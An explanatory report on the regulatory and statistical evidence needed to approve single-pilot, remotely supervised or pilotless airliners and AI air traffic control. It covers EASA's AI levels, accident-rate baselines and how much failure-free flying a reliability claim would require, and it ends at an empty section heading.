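# Moving from piloted to remote and autonomous aircraft, and the evidence regulators would need to accept AI air traffic control

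## The proposed steps and who must approve them

Airliners fly with two pilots, and human controllers on the ground keep the aircraft apart. Manufacturers, researchers and regulators have for some years discussed removing these people in stages. Airliners would go from two pilots to one, then to supervisors on the ground who each watch several aircraft, and finally to no human pilot. Traffic control would start with software that warns controllers and end with AI that issues the instructions itself. Nearly every stage removes someone who can now notice and correct a mistake. The usual test for such a stage is an equivalent level of safety, which means that whoever proposes the change has to show that it is at least as safe as what it replaces.

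### Who does what on a flight today

On an airline flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, reads checklists, works the radio and speaks up when something looks wrong. Either can land the aircraft alone if the other falls ill. For most of the flight, the autopilot moves the controls. It holds the altitude, heading and speed that the pilots select, or follows the route they have entered, and it can land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports. The pilots decide where to go and whether to divert, and they take over when the autopilot disconnects or does something they did not want.

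Who keeps an aircraft away from other traffic depends on the flight rules. The *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024), from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, calls the party accountable for this the "designated separator". Under visual flight rules, the pilot is the separator and watches for other aircraft through the window. Under instrument flight rules, which airliners almost always use, the separator is an air traffic controller working from radar. The controller keeps every pair of aircraft at least a separation minimum apart, for example 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Anything closer is called a loss of separation. Controllers still give most instructions by voice, and the pilot reads each one back and can refuse one that would endanger the aircraft.

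If the controller and both crews miss a conflict, the last defence is the airborne collision-avoidance system. Today's airliners carry a version called TCAS II, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they could collide. With well under a minute to go, it displays and announces an order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Pilots must follow the order even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, and on most aircraft they fly the manoeuvre by hand.

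### From two pilots to none

The smallest proposed change is extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot is alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is already good enough for this and that eMCO could lead to flights with one pilot throughout. But for hours at a time, no second pilot would cross-check the one flying, and if that pilot fell ill or dozed off, the other would have to wake up and reach the seat before taking over. EASA therefore lists an advanced cockpit that lowers the pilot's workload among the measures eMCO would need.

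Single-pilot operations (SiPO) put one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. This now removes the cross-check even from the phases of flight with the least time to correct an error. There is also no second pilot to take over, so if the only pilot collapses, automation or somebody on the ground has to land the aircraft.

With remote supervision, nobody on board can fly the aircraft. One or more people on the ground oversee several highly automated aircraft and step in when needed. They cannot smell smoke or feel a vibration, they divide their attention, and they reach the aircraft only through a data link. JARUS also points out that existing flight rules assume a pilot on board who can "see and avoid" other traffic, and do not accept a sensor-based "detect and avoid" system as a substitute. SESAR JU, the EU's public-private partnership for air traffic research, wants remotely piloted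 aircraft in the most tightly controlled airspace to carry detect-and-avoid equipment that performs at least as well as TCAS II and see-and-avoid.

In the last step, no human pilot is on board or on the ground, so nobody can take over the flight. A controller could still send the aircraft instructions but could not fly it.

### From alerts to instructions

Controllers already use software that projects aircraft tracks forward and warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. The controller still scans the screen, finds the solution and gives the instruction, so no safeguard formally disappears, although controllers who trust the alerts may scan less.

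Software that advises the controller goes further, and SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, part of the 2025 European master plan for air traffic management, describes two versions of it. In one, the software displays all the feasible options and the controller, as "enhanced decision-maker", chooses between them. In the other, it computes a best solution, which the controller, now a "director", checks and may improve. The safeguard at risk is the controller's independently worked-out answer, because a controller who starts from the software's solution can overlook a factor the software left out.

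After that, the AI gives the instructions under human oversight. In SESAR JU's "supervisor" role, the controller decides which aircraft the automation guides, monitors the automation and can override it. Nobody approves each instruction beforehand any more, so a wrong one can reach a cockpit before the controller has read it. Under looser oversight, the controller becomes a "safeguarder", and the system runs by itself but suggests handing back some control when it detects that it is close to leaving the conditions it was designed for. This protects the traffic only as far as the system can detect its own limits, which is much harder to test than whether it solves ordinary conflicts.

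Once an AI issues instructions on its own, no human controller is there to countermand them. The remaining defences are in the aircraft: TCAS and a pilot who can query an odd instruction. The steps toward remote and autonomous aircraft remove that pilot from the cockpit. If the safety argument for an AI controller relies on crews to catch some of the AI's errors, it would have to be redone once aircraft without crews entered the same airspace. Similarly, a safety argument for a pilotless aircraft that relies on an attentive human controller would have to be redone once an AI replaced that controller.

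### The EASA AI levels

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority the human keeps, where authority means being able to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines Levels 1A to 3B. EASA (2026) describes a Level 0 below them, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The table places the steps on this scale.

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority | In flight | In traffic control |
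|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Not affected | Below the proposed steps | Below the proposed steps |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person sees | Full | Traffic detection by camera | Alerts |
| 1B | Supports a person's choice between options | Full | Advice on diverting | Advice |
| 2A | Carries out actions under direction; the person can cross-check every decision | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Sending an instruction the controller has chosen |
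| 2B | Takes some decisions itself; the person monitors and can intervene in every action | Partial | Virtual co-pilot for eMCO or SiPO | Instructions under close oversight |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person overrides when an alert calls for it | Limited | Remote supervision of several aircraft | Instructions with a controller as safeguarder |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | No human pilot | Instructions alone |

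Some of these placements come from EASA, which gives a virtual co-pilot as its example of 2B and an operator supervising a fleet of drones as its example of 3A. The rest follow from the definitions and could change with the design. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) places reduced crews and "virtual co-controllers" at Level 2 in its text, while its timeline lists single-pilot airliners and automated conflict resolution under "Level 2 / 3A".

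Two features of the scale are easy to miss. It applies only to the AI system and not to the whole flight, so an eMCO flight that relied on conventional software would have no AI level at all, however much it was automated. And a system's level is fixed. EASA assigns the highest level that the system's full capability reaches, even if it spends most of its time doing less, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. (SESAR JU numbers its own automation levels differently: its level 4, the safeguarder, corresponds most closely to EASA's 3A.)

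EASA's original scale had a single Level 3, with people involved only in design and oversight. By 2023 EASA had split it into 3A, which a human can override, and 3B, which a human cannot, and it mentioned a drone that loses its control link as one way to tell them apart. Any aircraft that people supervise over a data link also needs some programmed behaviour for the minutes when the link is down and nobody can intervene. Since the highest capability sets the level, a remotely supervised airliner might well count as 3B, even though a human could override it while the link was working.

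EASA has not settled the matter, but in June 2026 it published draft guidance that explores Level 3 for the first time (EASA, 2026). The guidance covers operations where the human is either remotely present or absent, and it was open for comment until August. According to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human.

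EASA scales its checks on training data and models to the AI's level and to the harm a failure could do. A higher level can also affect who is accountable. Up to Level 2, EASA regards accountability as unchanged, with the pilot or controller answering for the operation. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, and EASA says the question of who answers for it will need specific work.

### Who approves what

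No single body can approve any of these steps. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention but does not issue certifications. Governments write the standards into their own law and issue the approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with national authorities.

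| What needs approval | ICAO standards | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Annex 8 | EASA certifies the type | FAA certifies the type |
| Flight operations, including the minimum crew | Annex 6 | National authorities usually certify the airline, under EU rules | FAA certifies the airline |
| Air navigation services | Annex 11 | National authorities usually approve the service provider's change | FAA runs the service, and a separate FAA office oversees it |
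| Pilot and controller licences | Annex 1 | National authorities issue them, under EU rules | FAA issues them |

Each approval is required separately. Regulators have certified several light business jets for one pilot, but a US airline could not fly one in scheduled service with a single pilot, because the FAA's operating rules for airlines require at least two, whatever the aircraft's certificate permits. SiPO therefore needs a certified cockpit, a changed operating rule and a new kind of pilot training. Remote supervision also needs approval for the ground station and data link, and a licence for the supervisor. For a pilotless flight abroad, the Chicago Convention also requires special authorisation from every country on the route.

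An AI controller would go through a different approval process. In the EU, the service provider manages the change, and the authority's approval covers the hardware, software, procedures and personnel together. SESAR JU expects controller licensing and the certification of traffic systems to evolve, with a controller's competence depending more on operating the system and less on knowing particular airspace.

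Europe has started on the legal work. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for its rulemaking on AI, lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would add them to the rules of each domain. Only the draft guidance covers Level 3.

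International bodies have done less to prepare for the later steps. JARUS found that, as of early 2024, most of ICAO's work on new kinds of aircraft concerned remotely piloted aircraft that fly under instrument flight rules and carry no passengers.

### The 2020 dates and the position in late 2026

In its first AI roadmap, EASA (2020) showed single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. It labelled these dates an industry "prognostic" and noted that they were based on the roadmaps of major manufacturers, but many people have since repeated them as the regulator's plan.

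Three years later, EASA's second roadmap gave later dates. It put reduced crews at around 2035 and advanced automation between 2035 and 2050, first with human supervision and then without it. It moved "autonomy" beyond 2050, but it now defined the word more narrowly, as a system's ability to change its own goal or domain of use without outside control. An airliner doesn't need that ability to fly without a human pilot. For pilotless airliners, the forecast therefore moved from 2035 to some point between 2035 and 2050. EASA justified the post-2050 date by the state of AI technology in 2023, which is a poor guide to the technology in late 2026.

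The 2030 date for single-pilot airliners is now out of reach because EASA has delayed its decision on eMCO, a smaller step than single-pilot flight, from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency had concluded that nobody can sufficiently show that one pilot is as safe as two with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025).

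Air traffic control may now automate before the cockpit does. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, wrote that cockpit autonomy had been "running out of steam" in Europe while control centres might automate further. SESAR JU gives dates of 2035 for the director role across Europe and 2045 for the safeguarder role in certain phases of flight. It gives no date for traffic control without a human.

No law fixes either sequence. EASA called its 2035 date a prediction, not a formal target. It expects commercial air transport to go step by step, but has noticed the drone industry pushing to reach the last step sooner. Air taxis will probably skip the crew reductions, since most designs have only one pilot. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, told Aviation Week in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that their makers had clearly described piloted flight as a first step,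 with unmanned air taxis to follow. Many small cargo aircraft also fly with a single pilot, and they carry no passengers, so going straight to remote supervision would be a smaller change for them than for an airliner with two pilots.

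## Deciding what "as safe as a human" means

Testing for an equivalent level of safety requires first choosing which harm to count, what unit of activity to measure it against, which humans to use for comparison, and which conditions to include. These choices can determine the result before any testing starts.

### The four choices

Even the number of accidents in a year depends on which organization counts them. For 2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 airline accidents, 8 of them fatal. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* lists 85, with 4 fatal, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 101, with 12 fatal. Much of the gap comes from definitions. The Foundation includes every aircraft model certified for more than 14 passengers and counts a serious injury as an accident, so turbulence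 accounts for 26 of its 101. IATA requires a death or heavy damage and leaves out aircraft under 5,700 kilograms. The trend in fatal accidents also depends on the source. Between 2024 and 2025, they fell from 10 to 4 in ICAO's count and rose from 7 to 8 in IATA's, though deaths rose in both.

The safety comparison also depends on whose deaths are counted. IATA's "fatality risk" covers only people on board, which leaves out 35 of the 429 deaths in IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The crash of a UPS freighter at Louisville in November 2025 killed 3 crew and 12 people on the ground. If the aircraft had flown without a crew, the crash would have added nothing to the fatality risk.

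In air traffic control, collisions are so rare that service providers count losses of separation instead. CANSO, the providers' own trade association, accepts in *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) that this has served the public well, but warns that such counts are becoming less able to show that risk is under control. An AI could make this worse, because if it kept aircraft 5.1 nautical miles apart all day where the minimum is 5, it would have a perfect record but almost no margin for a late turn. Human controllers often leave more room than required.

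The choice of unit can distort the comparison just as much. Of the Flight Safety Foundation's 101 accidents, 30 happened en route. If cruise makes up 70% of flying hours, an hour of cruise is less than half as risky as an average hour. Extended minimum-crew operations could then double the risk in cruise and still leave it below the average for whole flights. A controller's safety can be measured per hour worked or per aircraft handled, among other units. Say an AI handles 20 aircraft where a person handled 10, with the same number of losses of separation per hour. The AI is as safe as the person per hour, twice as safe per aircraft, and about four times as safe per pair of aircraft that could collide, because 10 aircraft form 45 pairs and 20 form 190.

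Regulators would also have to decide which humans the AI should match. Airlines worldwide had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, according to IATA, but the rate was 0.72 for its member airlines and 3.09 for non-members. Five-year averages by region run from 0.18 in North Asia to 9.37 in Africa. Pilots are only part of the reason, since aircraft, airports and oversight differ too. Still, if a typical member airline replaced its crews with an AI and its accident rate rose to the world average, it would have nearly twice as many accidents.

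Human averages also include the performance of tired people. An AI that outperforms a controller at the end of a night shift may still be worse than the same controller when rested, so that result would support using the AI only on similar shifts. Accident rates reflect the combined work of two pilots and a controller, with TCAS as a backup, so outperforming a lone pilot in a simulator would not show that an AI can replace a crew. For an air taxi designed around one pilot, however, a lone pilot is the right baseline.

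The AI and human records must also come from matching conditions. Every AI component has an operational design domain, the declared set of conditions in which its designers mean it to work. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint US industry and FAA group, says that observers on normal airline flights noted adverse weather as a threat on almost 60% of them. If an AI flew only the remaining flights, its record would look better than it should next to that of crews who fly in all conditions.

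### The numbers regulators already use

A target level of safety is a stated maximum rate of accidents or failures, usually per flight hour. The best-known target applies to catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, meaning failures that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the probability of such a failure must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion) or less. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, even if the estimated probability meets that target.

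British regulators worked out the 10⁻⁹ figure in the era of Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

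Where airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically, ICAO's target allows a total vertical collision risk of 5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. At most half of that may be technical risk, which comes from aircraft that do not hold their height accurately. Operational risk comes mostly from crews and controllers who put an aircraft at the wrong level.

Pacific airspace missed the target in 2025. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* puts the risk there at 5.67×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flying hour, of which 5.45×10⁻⁹ is operational. With 3.8 million flying hours a year, that means one fatal accident in about 46 years, against 52 at the target, so nobody could tell from the accident record whether the airspace meets the target. The operational estimate relies on error reports from service providers, so an AI that logged every deviation could look worse than people who report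 only some of theirs.

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set a European limit under which air traffic management could contribute directly to at most 1.55×10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or 2.31×10⁻⁸ per flight. "Directly" means that the accident would not have happened without the traffic-management event. The limit covered the whole system in a country or in Europe, and providers needed a method for dividing it among individual hazards. EUROCONTROL left the limits for less serious incidents blank until it had enough data. EU regulations have since taken over this field, so the 2001 figure is more useful as a benchmark than as a statement of current law.

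The EUROCONTROL guidance *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* identifies many gaps and inconsistencies between these targets, and notes that different groups define the boundaries of air traffic management differently. Automation will blur those boundaries further. If the detect-and-avoid system on a pilotless aircraft misses a conflict, someone has to decide whether the accident counts towards the number allowed for the aircraft or the number allowed for traffic management.

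### Why a failure rate is not an accident rate

The table compares the three limits with the actual record, which IATA puts at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. The conversion assumes two hours per flight.

| Figure | Per flight hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FAA limit for aircraft systems | 10⁻⁹ | Each separate catastrophic failure condition |
| ICAO target for vertical collision risk | 5×10⁻⁹ | Fatal accidents from lost vertical spacing |
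| EUROCONTROL limit for traffic management | 1.55×10⁻⁸ | Accidents to which traffic management directly contributes |
| Actual fatal airline accidents | About 9×10⁻⁸ | All causes |

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one failure condition, so an AI certified to it would not necessarily be 90 times safer than a human crew, as comparing the first and last rows might suggest. A hundred such conditions, each at its limit, would add up to 10⁻⁷, which is about today's rate of fatal accidents from all causes. That total also leaves out accidents in which every system works as designed, such as when a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain, and an AI pilot could do the same. The FAA warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

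Removing the crew can also mean that the remaining equipment has to be more reliable. Engineers classify a failure partly by what the crew can do about it. If pilots can handle it but with significantly more work, the failure counts as major and is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. If nobody is there to handle it and the aircraft crashes, the same failure is catastrophic and has to be 10,000 times rarer.

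### The saves that nobody records

Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and people who want to remove pilots often cite that figure. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study, argues that the figure rests on a biased sample. It compares the problem to a story from the Second World War, in which engineers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had bullet holes until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Aviation has the opposite bias, because investigators study the few flights that end badly and almost nobody studies the millions on which a pilot or controller caught the problem.

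Air traffic control reports have the same bias. EASA has 34,460 reports of air traffic occurrences for 2019 to 2023, and 2,453 of them list human factors as a contributing cause, including one accident and 36 serious incidents. A controller who spots a conflict early and turns one aircraft ten degrees usually has no occurrence to report. The airline pilots and tower controllers whom Holbrook and colleagues interviewed likewise regarded adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job. The researchers did find evidence of such adaptations in flight recordings. For example, one crew reduced its selected speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet.

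The industry-FAA group also concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. Only one flight in ten goes as the crew planned it and entered it in the flight computer. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the group also found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. Some holding patterns in navigation databases are wrong, and pilots are expected to catch the errors. Regulators sometimes accept less precise equipment because they assume that a pilot will cross-check it.

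Holbrook (2024), in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, estimates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. The figures already given lead to a similar number. If human error is involved in 80% of accidents, IATA's 2025 rate implies one such accident in about 950,000 flights. Crews handle a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, or 190,000.

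A ratio like this shows how often pilots step in, but not how often they prevent an accident. If every malfunction they handled would otherwise have caused a crash, one flight in five would crash without them. But most malfunctions are minor, and automation could probably deal with many of them.

Some organisations now collect data on good performance directly. Observers at the British and Irish air traffic services watch controllers at work and record habits such as active listening and "defensive controlling". According to *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion piece, a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University has searched video of simulator sessions for things that pilots did well. Such data help with training and design, but a regulator still can't tell from them how many crashes people prevent.

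### How the verdict flips

A rough example shows how much depends on that number. The world's airlines make 100 million flights in a little under three years. At the 2021–2025 rate, about 18 of those flights end in a fatal accident. If human error causes 80% of these accidents, and an AI replacing the pilots avoids nine out of ten of the accidents caused by human error, it would prevent about 13 accidents and about 5 would remain.

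The new total must also include accidents that pilots prevent today and the AI would not, as well as any that only an AI would cause. It is therefore 18 − 13, or 5, plus these added accidents. A fifth of flights have a malfunction, so there are 20 million malfunctions to compare the added accidents with.

| Lost saves per 100 million flights | As a share of malfunctions | Fatal accidents with the AI | Compared with today's 18 |
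|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 | 72% fewer |
| 5 | 1 in 4 million | 10 | 44% fewer |
| 13 | 1 in 1.5 million | 18 | The same |
| 50 | 1 in 400,000 | 55 | 3 times as many |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 205 | 11 times as many |

An AI would be less safe than pilots if it let more than 13 disasters happen that pilots would have prevented, or one per 1.5 million malfunctions. Nobody knows the true figure nearly that precisely, and measuring it directly would take far more flying than a trial could offer. An AI would prevent many of the disasters that pilots do. But if pilots now prevent a disaster in one malfunction out of 10,000, they prevent 2,000 disasters, and the AI would have to prevent all but 13 of them to break even.

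The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group names five flights on which crews had to rely on their own judgement because checklists didn't cover the situation or it was wholly unexpected. One was US Airways 1549, which lost both engines to birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The five date from 2003 to 2010, when airlines made well over 100 million flights. The group gave them as examples, not as a full count, but on their own they fall short of 13. The result therefore depends on less dramatic saves, such as one pilot noticing the other's wrong altitude, and nobody can tell what would have happened without them.

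### A fixed target or a comparison with people

An absolute target seems to avoid this problem. A regulator who demands, say, fewer than 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour does not need to know how many accidents humans prevent, or whether to use North Asia's safety record or Africa's. Engineers can divide the target among components, and it does not become easier to meet if human performance gets worse.

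But somebody has to choose the number, and it can become outdated. The 10⁻⁹ figure dates from when severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. Fatal accidents are now roughly ten times rarer than that, so an aircraft that used up the whole old allowance would be less safe than today's aircraft. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service. However, those aircraft had pilots on board who prevented some accidents, so their record cannot show that 10⁻⁹ is strict enough for aircraft without pilots on board.

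A standard based on comparison with people rises as flying gets safer. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so an AI that only matched the earlier record would have 60% more fatal accidents per flight than airlines have now. A fair comparison also counts the accidents that people prevent, at least in principle. But the human baseline may be bad as well as unknown. If a control centre is short of staff and its controllers are exhausted, an AI that only matches them is not good enough.

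A regulator can ask for both a comparison with human performance and an absolute safety target, and it probably should when a system replaces a pilot or controller. The comparison protects against losing something that people now provide, and the absolute target is needed in case the human baseline is poor. Even providers that met EUROCONTROL's own limit had to add more safety wherever that was reasonable.

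### The cost of waiting

The ride-hailing company Uber argued that because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths, the safest course for air taxis is to reach full autonomy "as quickly as possible". On this view, people die during the time it takes to meet any standard. Holbrook and colleagues reply that the argument assumes pilots make flying less safe overall, which nobody can know without counting the accidents pilots prevent.

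An average of 198 people a year died on board airliners in 2021–2025. If the AI in the example lost no saves, it would cut that by 72%, and each year of delay would mean about 140 avoidable deaths. If it lost 50 saves per 100 million flights, about 400 more people would die each year than do now. This favours caution for airlines, because the AI could prevent at most 198 deaths a year, while the number it could add has no such limit.

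The case for caution is weaker where people have a worse safety record. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 13 fatal corporate jet accidents in 2025, compared with 12 for all the world's airliners. An AI could improve safety more in corporate jets, and waiting does more harm there relative to the risk of being wrong.

The delay argument also tends to combine two separate decisions, using AI and removing the pilot. An AI that warns a crew of a mistake, or takes over when both pilots are incapacitated, can prevent many of the accidents blamed on human error while the crew continues to prevent others. EASA has proposed giving AI components some credit for a net safety benefit, which could bring such systems into service sooner. If they are already on board, the only accidents that removing the pilot sooner could avoid are those the AI cannot prevent with a pilot present, such as when a crew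 wrongly overrides it.

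## How much flying would prove it

The most direct way to test whether a system meets a regulator's limit is to fly the system and count its failures. A system good enough for airline use will probably have none during a trial, so the regulator needs to know how much a failure-free trial can prove.

### A record with no failures

Suppose a system's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. In T hours it fails λT times on average, and the chance that it does not fail at all is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. That chance is about 37% when λT is 1 and 5% when λT is 3.

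So a system with a failure rate above 3/T has less than a 5% chance of getting through T hours without failing. If it gets through, the regulator can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, failure-free hours. The table gives the same calculation for other limits. It assumes that each of the 100 aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year and that the world's airlines make 39 million two-hour flights a year, roughly their 2025 traffic by IATA's figures.

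| Rate to rule out, per flight hour | Failure-free hours | 100 aircraft | All the world's airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (limit for a major failure) | 300,000 | 9 months | Less than 2 days |
| 9×10⁻⁸ (today's fatal accidents) | 34 million | 84 years | 5 months |
| 1.55×10⁻⁸ (EUROCONTROL's limit for traffic management) | 190 million | 480 years | 2.5 years |
| 5×10⁻⁹ (ICAO's target for vertical collision risk) | 600 million | 1,500 years | 8 years |
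| 10⁻⁹ (limit for a catastrophic failure) | 3 billion | 7,500 years | 39 years |

A manufacturer could realistically test for major failures this way in nine months. But if removing the crew makes such a failure catastrophic, the trial would take 7,500 years.

A system that only just met the 10⁻⁹ limit would have only a 5% chance of completing the 3 billion hours without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate would need to be about 13 times lower than the limit. If it failed once, the trial would have to grow to 4.7 billion hours, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

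Even a very large trial, with 1,000 aircraft flying for a year without a fatal accident, would rule out only fatal accident rates more than about eight times that of today's airlines. An AI with twice today's rate would still have an even chance of finishing the year without a fatal accident.

### The 1993 arguments and the replies

Two 1993 papers explain why cleverer testing can't get around these numbers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA started from a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. They noted that tests of such expensive systems rarely involve more than ten copies.

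Software usually becomes more reliable as engineers fix its bugs, so they could shorten testing by fitting a curve to the improvement and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs would so rarely cause a failure.

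Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, engineers had tested it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, they had tested it for 70 times the estimate at that point. They also pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount.

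Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit is limited because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three teams write separate versions of a program and a voting system takes the majority answer, two versions have to fail together to cause harm. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two coincide about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce.

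Showing that the software versions in a very reliable system fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together 1,000 times more often than independence predicts, and a 100-year test would most likely not reveal this. The same problem could affect AI components that check each other, since two models trained on similar flight recordings may well both make errors in the same rare situation.

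Littlewood and Strigini objected that nobody could know in advance that a system had reached 10⁻⁹. Their example was the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Neither paper argued that software cannot reach 10⁻⁹, and Littlewood and Strigini thought it was a reasonable requirement, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

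The aviation industry already certified software without such a demonstration. Its software standard, DO-178, prescribes good development practice and sets no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating them are not trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that nobody could give such a proof, but objected that good practice was not enough to replace it.

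Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that defenders of the standard were citing the pair's earlier argument in its favour. The defenders reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard is right not to ask for it. Other engineers wanted stricter practices but rejected any use of probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini answered that the two camps disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. Hardly anyone had collected the data needed to settle it, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

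They also corrected some of their supporters, who said they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so testing could demonstrate lower failure rates, though the doubt is then about whether the test set-up is right.

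A more practical approach is to avoid needing such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance from 1991, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. The crew is one of the separate safety mechanisms on today's airliners.

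### Comparing an AI with the human record

Showing that an AI is safer than people takes less flying than showing that its fatal accident rate is no more than 10⁻⁹, because airlines today have fatal accidents about 90 times more often than that. Suppose an AI's true fatal accident rate is half that of people. The regulator wants at most a 5% chance of approving an AI that is no safer than people. The manufacturer wants its safer AI to have at least an 80% chance of passing, a probability called the power of the test.

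Both get what they want if the trial is long enough for people to have 21 fatal accidents on average and the AI passes with 13 or fewer. An AI at the human rate would pass 4.3% of the time. An AI at half the human rate would average 10.5 accidents and pass 82.5% of the time. (A trial long enough for 19.5 human accidents, with a pass mark of 12, would just do as well.)

At the human rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, 21 fatal accidents would take 118 million flights, or about 235 million hours. All the world's airlines together fly that much in three years, but 100 aircraft would need nearly 600 years. The amount of flying needed also depends heavily on how good the AI is.

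| AI's true rate of fatal accidents | Accidents people would have in the trial | Flights needed | Years for all the world's airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the human rate | 5 | 28 million | 0.7 |
| Half | 21 | 118 million | 3 |
| Three quarters | About 90 | 500 million | 13 |
| Nine tenths | About 600 | 3.4 billion | 87 |

An AI exactly as safe as people would fail this test 95% of the time, however long the trial, so the test is a poor fit for a standard that requires only an equivalent level of safety. To approve such an AI, the regulator has to decide how much more dangerous than people an AI can be before the test must reject it. If that limit is twice as dangerous, the trial needs only half as much flying, or 59 million flights, and an AI as safe as people passes 82.5% of the time. The regulator then accepts that an AI with, say, 50% more fatal accidents than people could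 also pass fairly often.

These calculations treat the human rate as exact, although it is based on only about 30 fatal accidents in five years. If the true rate is lower, the trial has to be longer.

Losses of separation are much more common than accidents. Their rate depends on the airspace and on how the provider detects them, so the rates used here, one per 10,000 flight hours and one per 100,000, are only round examples. Human controllers would have 21 losses in 210,000 flight hours at the higher rate and in 2.1 million at the lower. A control centre with an average of 100 aircraft in its airspace, day and night, handles 876,000 flight hours a year. It could finish the comparison in about three months at the higher rate, or about two and a half years at the lower. The same centre would need 220 years without an accident to check EUROCONTROL's accident limit directly.

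### What breaks the sums

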